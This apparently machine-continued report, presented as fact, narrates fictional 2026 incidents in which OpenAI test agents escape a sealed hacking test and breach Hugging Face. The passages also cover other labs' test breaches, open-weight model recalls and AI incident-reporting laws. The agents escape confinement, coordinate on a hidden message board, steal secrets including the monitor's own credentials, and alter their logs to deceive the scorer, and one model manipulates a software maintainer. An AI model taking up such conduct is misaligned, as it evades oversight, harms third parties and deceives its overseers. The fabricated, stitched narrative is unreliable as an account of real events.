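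It is harder to say how much of that time Hugging Face took to detect the intrusion. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If the attack ended on Monday, staff must have known by Saturday, so the two accounts conflict.

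Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate suspicious events from harmless ones, raised the first alarm. Staff then fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts over that weekend had not reached anyone that quickly.

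By 16 July Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public that an autonomous AI system was responsible. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. It could lock the agents out of its own systems but could not shut the agents down, because they ran on OpenAI's computers.

### An open-weight model for the forensic work

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried hosted models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one.

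Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company finished in hours an analysis that it thought would normally take days. It also avoided sending the credentials in the log to anyone else, which it would have had to do with a hosted model, even one that cooperated.

Katie Moussouris warned that Anthropic's June fix would make Fable 5 worse for defenders. Hugging Face's trouble with refused requests supports her warning, though the older safeguards might have refused the same requests.

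Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but it did not argue against safeguards on hosted models. Running a model is harder for a small company without suitable hardware. A model's developer could instead approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a company that first asks for approval during an attack has to wait while the attacker carries on.

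### How OpenAI found out

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first extract internal data | |
| 13 | The intrusion ends | |
| 16 | Discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI it has already replaced stolen credentials that OpenAI found | Connects the two incidents, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
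| 21 | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, where the agents were also gaining unauthorised access. The alert did not mention Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

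The alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the first leak from Hugging Face, and about six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began and told the public after ten days. Tom's Hardware incorrectly reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face.

OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

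Finding every copy of the models took much longer. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that few people had been using. Organizations that used Log4j had struggled to list their copies of it, but they had not written that software, whereas OpenAI had built these models itself and kept them on computers it controlled.

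Almost all of these times come from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and looked at events from 26 June to 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could check what the agents had done, but not the warnings in May or any of OpenAI's response, which fell outside those dates. OpenAI also paid CrowdStrike, as an adviser, to check its main findings.

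METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR also suggested that narrower first inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. A company's detection time would be a good fact to start with.

### The earlier warnings

OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The main ones were these:

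- In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents on an improvised message board. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool noticed agents probing the research network. Staff traced this to the hacking test and to the message board, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
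- On 5 July, six days before the breach, staff investigating a server failure found that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, fixed the weakness and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI's responders investigated promptly in June and July, but they treated each event as a separate technical fault. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. The alerts were probably easier to dismiss because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test may seem to be doing its assigned task. The State Department's staff had a similar reason to dismiss their alert in 2023, but they investigated it.

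OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he considered analysing agents' logs a basic part of monitoring and did not know why leading AI developers did not do it.

His criticism is fair, but reading logs is not always enough. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood found the agents had put a lot of effort into altering the records of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would not catch them cheating. Developers therefore need records that their agents cannot edit.

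OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' actions and the reasoning they write as they work. In August it was still developing rules on which behaviour must be reported and who may halt a test, three years after O'Brien and colleagues recommended such preparation.

### What a faster shutdown would have saved

OpenAI began stopping the tests about 205 hours after the first leak from Hugging Face. Detection took 97% of that time. Stopping every agent the instant the alert arrived would have saved less than six hours.

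OpenAI had time to prevent the breach, but nobody there knew on 8 July that its agents had regained internet access. They did so just after midnight UTC that day, about 76 hours before they first got data out of Hugging Face. In the warning-time formula, *p* was zero because OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its own test, and *u* was under six hours if it worked as quickly as it did on 19 July, which left about 70 hours to spare. But the formula starts from a warning, and OpenAI could not use its power to stop the test until somebody there knew it was necessary.

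A daily check for test agents on the internet would have been frequent enough to stop these agents before they reached Hugging Face. Even if the check had come a full day after they got out, and staff had then needed six hours to stop them, there would have been about 46 hours to spare. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, a daily check would have been too slow, because they went from running commands on one machine to administrator control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

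This case seriously limits the weak form of the claim. OpenAI controlled the models and the computers they ran on, as the weak form requires, and was willing to stop the models once it understood the problem. But the first company to respond was the victim, Hugging Face, which had no control over the models.

### Other breaches by AI agents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic began reading records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three breaches of real organisations by 24 July. It searched 141,006 test runs, six of which had caused the breaches. Willison (2026) dates the earliest breach to April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the breaches before the review.

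Anthropic's two-day search is good evidence for Delangue's view, since it found something that had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic knew what to look for after OpenAI's announcement, but agents reaching the internet during a sealed test is not an obscure problem.

The table gives Anthropic's case and three others. Most of the dates come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

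| Case | Date of event | Date the company knew | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies during a test | May | Unclear | 18 September |
| Meta's model breaches a company during a test | Unclear | Unclear, but by 5 August | 5 August |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | 24 September |

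Only Anthropic's row is complete. Within three days of finding the breaches, the company had told the affected organisations it could reach, and it told the public three days after that. The other rows show only how long the public waited, which was 98 days for the Australian portal and between 110 and 140 days for Google. Some of that time may have passed before the breaches were detected, and some between detection and disclosure.

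Google disclosed its case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare case himself after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only statistics about health spending, and his government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic attributed its breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular that gave the models internet access. A spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, more than seven weeks before Google's disclosure. It is not clear when Irregular or Google connected the problem to the May test.

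People outside the companies discovered some cases. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a website of the US Education Department. It also found attempts in May and June to hack Canada's national library and archives, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Both sets of attempts failed.

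In a July incident that was not a breach, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising on randomly chosen pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in October.

### What the companies paused

A developer that pauses before anything goes wrong doesn't have to detect a fault in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the second half of 2026, mostly after incidents.

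| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August | All its cybersecurity tests, and later some of its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models to prepare them for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could use software tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
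| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th. *Path to Astra*, a company post from September, gives a later date for the largest run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was still delaying the release of its next model, Astra, in late August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said earlier that month that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

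News reports differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An Associated Press report linked it to agents probing US government websites over the summer. By the Press Trust's account, OpenAI was reacting to a failure of the protections it had strengthened after July.

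According to the Associated Press timeline, OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This was easier than withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT because customers did not yet have the new model, but it still delayed a more capable product.

Anthropic's November delay was different because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, it did not follow a particular incident. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects. Existing models stayed available.

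Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though he recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. This is plausible, since Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and would extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

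Anthropic says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones. Even if the company doesn't go beyond six weeks, it has given its safety staff more time than OpenAI did with its two-week pause in August.

Outsiders cannot easily check a pause in training, though they can check a pause in releases by seeing whether a model is on sale. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of the month in which training should have begun, and nobody outside the company would have noticed if training had started on time. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed its repairs after the July breach, but both belong to OpenAI.

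Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and METR published its first results in November. This gives an outside group some chance to check the company's promises, but it is unclear whether METR can confirm that a particular training run has not started, or can disclose it publicly if Anthropic starts one early.

Amodei wants the law to require what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his November essay asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. He also wants governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. But he opposes stopping AI development altogether,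 arguing that authoritarian states must not take the lead.

### What officials did

Government officials had less to do with the July response than with the Fable 5 shutdown a month earlier. Reuters, as quoted by Paganini (2026), reported that the FBI knew about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had noticed it. The FBI declined to comment to Fortune, and the date it learned of the attack is not public. Hugging Face did not know at that stage who was responsible, so a report to the FBI could not by itself have led anyone to contact OpenAI.

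In late August, more than six weeks after the breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. These steps may help establish what happened, but they did not restrict any model.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread through the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under that act. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a closed environment. Schneier also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Commerce's reaction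 to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June makes that hard to dispute.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

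In a later review, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift" the model from the attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. An operator who sees such an attack in progress should therefore cut the model's access rather than rely on telling it to stop.

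## Models that have already been downloaded

The operator of a hosted model can cut it off, as one could have done when Mythos 5 kept up its attack. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because each copy runs on its owner's computer without contacting the developer. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

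Log4j's maintainers had a similar problem, but most owners of vulnerable copies wanted the fix. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software will prefer the version without the fix.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

When a developer releases a model's parameters, it can't apply monitoring, safety classifiers or bans on individual users to copies on other people's machines. These safeguards all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests. But because that training is stored in the parameters, anyone who has them can often undo it easily by training the model further.

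Anthropic tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had trained to find security flaws and released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. But AISI, which sells no models, also met little resistance from open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

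A government can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but the developer cannot remotely delete copies that people have already downloaded. The FBI could delete web shells in 2021 because each one accepted commands over the internet. Officials would first have to find out who has a copy of the model, and even then they could not delete it from a private computer the same way.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

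In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released an open-weight model called R1. Millions of people downloaded the company's chatbot app within days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then moved quickly:

- On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. Garante's *AI* (2025) gives the company 20 days to answer.
- On 29 January DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, that European data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.
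- On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that registered users could still log in through the website. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

The Garante could act within two days because EU law already let it impose such a limit. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches, including storing Italians' data in China and publishing a privacy policy only in English. DeepSeek had already removed the app, perhaps because of the Garante's question, so the order mainly affected people using the website.

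The order did not cover DeepSeek's model. The model and code were freely available, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, so someone in Milan could still download and run R1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists further open-weight models that DeepSeek released in May and December 2025.

This gap hardly mattered because the Garante was worried about personal data reaching China, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer does not need to send DeepSeek anything. If the Garante had been worried about what the model could help people do, such as break into computers, its order would have achieved very little.

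### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

Runway, a New York company, offered the parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, on Hugging Face. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, a large index of online images used to train such tools, contained links to sexual images of children. They also identified an older, lightly filtered Stable Diffusion model as the most popular one for generating explicit images. Runway removed that model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

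Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. But only days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question hastened the removal.

By 7 September, nine days after the removal, another account had put a copy on Hugging Face. The site's download counter for that copy showed 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The figure fell, so it must count only recent downloads. Like the Log4j counts, it is an imperfect guide to the number of users, and it does not show what people made with the model. But people were clearly still using it more than a year after Runway withdrew it.

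A copy was easy to find. In July 2025, aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that Runway's page had disappeared (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), and someone replied with the name of a copy that had the same content.

### What anyone can still do

Hosting sites can remove a model, which makes it harder to find but does not delete existing copies. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short notice period before removal, and its users organised to save the models. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Notice makes withdrawal easier for customers of a hosted model like GPT-4o, but when a model can be downloaded, it also gives people time to make copies.

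Cloud companies have more control over the largest models because few people can run them at home. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need 320 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times what the largest home graphics cards hold. Most users therefore pay a provider to run the model, and the provider could monitor them and block misuse.

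Providers do not seem to do this reliably. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's published security fixes for Firefox into attacks before users received the update. It succeeded against all six releases they tried, and no provider, including Z.ai, stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could make the same claim.

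This control also weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for home graphics cards match the most advanced ones within a year. Limits set by cloud companies can therefore delay the spread of an ability only until a model that has it can run on an ordinary computer.

A ban on a service works when the service causes the harm, as Italy's order did for personal data. When the harm comes from a model's abilities, no one has full control once the developer publishes the parameters. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay was better than none, but Verizon found that owners took a median of 32 days to repair the flaws it studied in firewalls and similar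 devices. The White House's voluntary reviews may not help either, since they reportedly do not cover open models yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### How far behind open models are

Withdrawing a hosted model does little good once people can download one that is just as capable. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performed as well as a new open one and counting the time between the two releases.

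Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a general measure from CAISI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) used a public index of general ability and measured the lag in days.

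| Source and date | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
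| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On AISI's tests, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's average gap for general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four months would be nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure.

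Anthropic puts GLM-5.3 closer to the best closed models than Epoch AI does. Kumari reports that in one test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview was less than five months older. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months, if counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's index is probably the better guide to overall hacking ability, because a model can do unusually well on a single test.

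### What a withdrawal buys

If an open model matches a hosted model *L* days after the hosted model's release, withdrawing the hosted model *t* days after release keeps that level of ability from the public for at most *L* − *t* days. Withdrawing it after *L* days no longer keeps that ability from the public, but it still protects the model's own users from faults such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Fable 5 went offline three days after its release. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out on 4 November, anyone could download a model that scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's general index. Even if Commerce had never lifted its controls, the shutdown would have kept that level of general ability from the public for about 145 days. For the specific weakness Amazon reported, the delay may have been zero, since Anthropic says weaker models could already do the same thing.

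The lag in the table is an average across many tests, so an open model may match a particular dangerous ability sooner or later than that. Raschka points out that labs may also have had their models privately for some time before releasing them. That would make the true lag longer and give a developer more time to warn defenders before release.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to use it. The programme gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's parameters came out. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a paper on 13 large companies in the programme. The number of flaws they disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms without access, but by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China.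 The second comparison is probably fairer because it involves more similar firms. Both figures count disclosed flaws, which have not necessarily been fixed.

Volunteer maintainers gain less from the extra months. In four months at their autumn pace, they would patch only about 400 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

The Firefox test also suggests that software makers could gain time by changing how they release fixes. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12, so even Firefox's weekly updates leave attackers enough time. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. The danger varies, since similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team had spent about $100,000 on computing.

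### The case for open models

The main advantage of an open model is that nobody can take it away from its users. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it in one evening. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the shutdown as an opening for Chinese rivals. Users of open models can also keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the parameters.

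Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help criminals as much as they help small security teams test their own networks.

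Defenders already use downloaded models, as Hugging Face did in July when hosted models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer to adapt. The slow repair of Log4j supports his argument, but Hugging Face's experience shows that keeping defenders dependent on hosted models can leave them without help.

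Mazin Gilbert, of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, makes the weaker argument that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. This helps organisations that want a safe model, but it doesn't stop people who prefer the unsafe one from using it.

### Stolen parameters

If someone steals the parameters of a hosted model, the developer faces the same problem as after an open release, because it can shut down its own service but not the stolen copy.

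Unlike a developer who releases a model, a thief may keep the copy secret. Fewer people can then use it, but defenders may not know they need to prepare. Hosting sites and cloud companies would also have a clear legal reason to remove a stolen model, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a licence that allows almost any use.

Theft also removes the lag, so Glasswing's partners could have lost their head start immediately if somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April. Developers therefore need to secure the parameters before anything goes wrong. That may be hard, since OpenAI's own agents obtained hundreds of the company's passwords and other secrets in July. If thieves already had the model, a shutdown like the one Commerce ordered in June would make matters worse, because defenders would lose access while the thieves kept theirs.

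## Reporting deadlines and powers to stop a model

To stop a dangerous model, officials need to know about the danger and have the legal power to act. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with an export law that may not cover chatbots, and Hugging Face could not tell law enforcement whose agents had attacked it. Lawmakers have passed or proposed deadlines for reporting AI incidents and powers to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

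The United States has been trying to introduce reporting deadlines for cyberattacks since 2022, and the law behind that effort is a good case for measuring how long rulemaking takes.

### Nearly six years for one reporting rule

In December 2020, US agencies and companies discovered that spies had entered their networks through SolarWinds software. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. Victims could mostly choose whether to tell the government. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* links the two attacks to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022.

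CIRCIA requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law covers, and the reporting requirements don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

CISA published its proposed rule on cyber incident reporting in April 2024, a few weeks after the date Congress had set. It then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and its own later target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also postponed meetings with affected companies that spring because its parent department's funding had lapsed. After missing a September target, CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November,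 according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

By 11 November, the rule had taken 71 months, or almost six years, counted from the SolarWinds discovery. Congress took 15 of those months, while CISA's rulemaking and the White House review took the other 56, almost four-fifths of the total. Legislators are therefore not always the slow part of government. Dickinson's complaint about the work needed to issue a rule fits this case much better.

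Some of the delay had a purpose. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that the proposal would send the agency too many minor reports, overlap with other federal rules and collect sensitive information from victims. The worry about volume is reasonable. If one in ten of those organisations reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 87 reports a day and would have to identify the urgent ones.

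But the delay has also prolonged a gap in reporting. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board could not tell how many attackers had used Log4Shell, partly because victims did not have to report attacks. More than four years later, most of the companies CIRCIA was meant to cover still have no duty to report under it.

### What AI developers have to report

California avoided a long rulemaking by writing the deadlines into the law itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, in autumn 2025, and its reporting duty began on 1 January 2026. To win over opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the law's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that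 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

The EU's AI Act is already binding, and a voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act does not bind anyone until January.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
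| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving an advanced model | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | A new state oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
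| EU code of practice | A serious incident, graded by type | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, for companies that sign |

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that companies must tell the EU about incidents immediately, which is stricter than the act's wording.

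California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must report the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to California.

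The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case better. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Whether a deadline speeds up the response

These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they do not directly make companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after tracing it to its own agents, so it would have met every deadline in the table without responding any faster.

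A deadline can still help detection indirectly, because a company that must report within 72 hours needs a written definition of an incident and somebody with the authority to decide whether an event meets it. If the law had made OpenAI's staff check each early warning against a list of reportable events, somebody might have asked sooner what the agents' message board meant. The list would have had to include events that had not yet hurt anyone.

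The clearer benefit of a reporting deadline is that officials learn of incidents sooner. Google, Meta and Anthropic all had breaches in tests run by Irregular, so an agency that received a report from one of them could have told the other two to check their own tests. Without a duty to report, officials depend on what companies choose to tell them. In August a Texas congressman, Greg Casar, asked Anthropic how often its internally used models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published his complaint that the company's reply did not address the question.

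Reporting rules can also slow a company down by bringing in its lawyers. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a law firm's advice on CIRCIA, recommends making the assessment of an event part of a "privileged internal investigation", which a company can usually keep out of court. A lawyer who knows the rules may help staff decide faster, but staff who are thinking about a future lawsuit may write less down and share less with other victims. CIRCIA's deadline starts to run only when a company "reasonably believes" an incident has happened, which gives it a reason to delay reaching that conclusion. But companies can be cautious even without a deadline, as Microsoft was with CISA in 2023.

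There is little measured evidence on which effect is larger. American defence contractors already have 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and listed companies have four business days once they decide that one is material. The same law firm says experience shows that such rules work best when companies plan for them in advance. That is plausible, but the firm sells help with compliance. The better evidence is about repair. Bitsight found that federal agencies bound by CISA's deadlines met them more often than other organisations did. This suggests that binding deadlines change behaviour, but it does not show whether a reporting deadline also speeds up the fix.

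### What the European Commission can order

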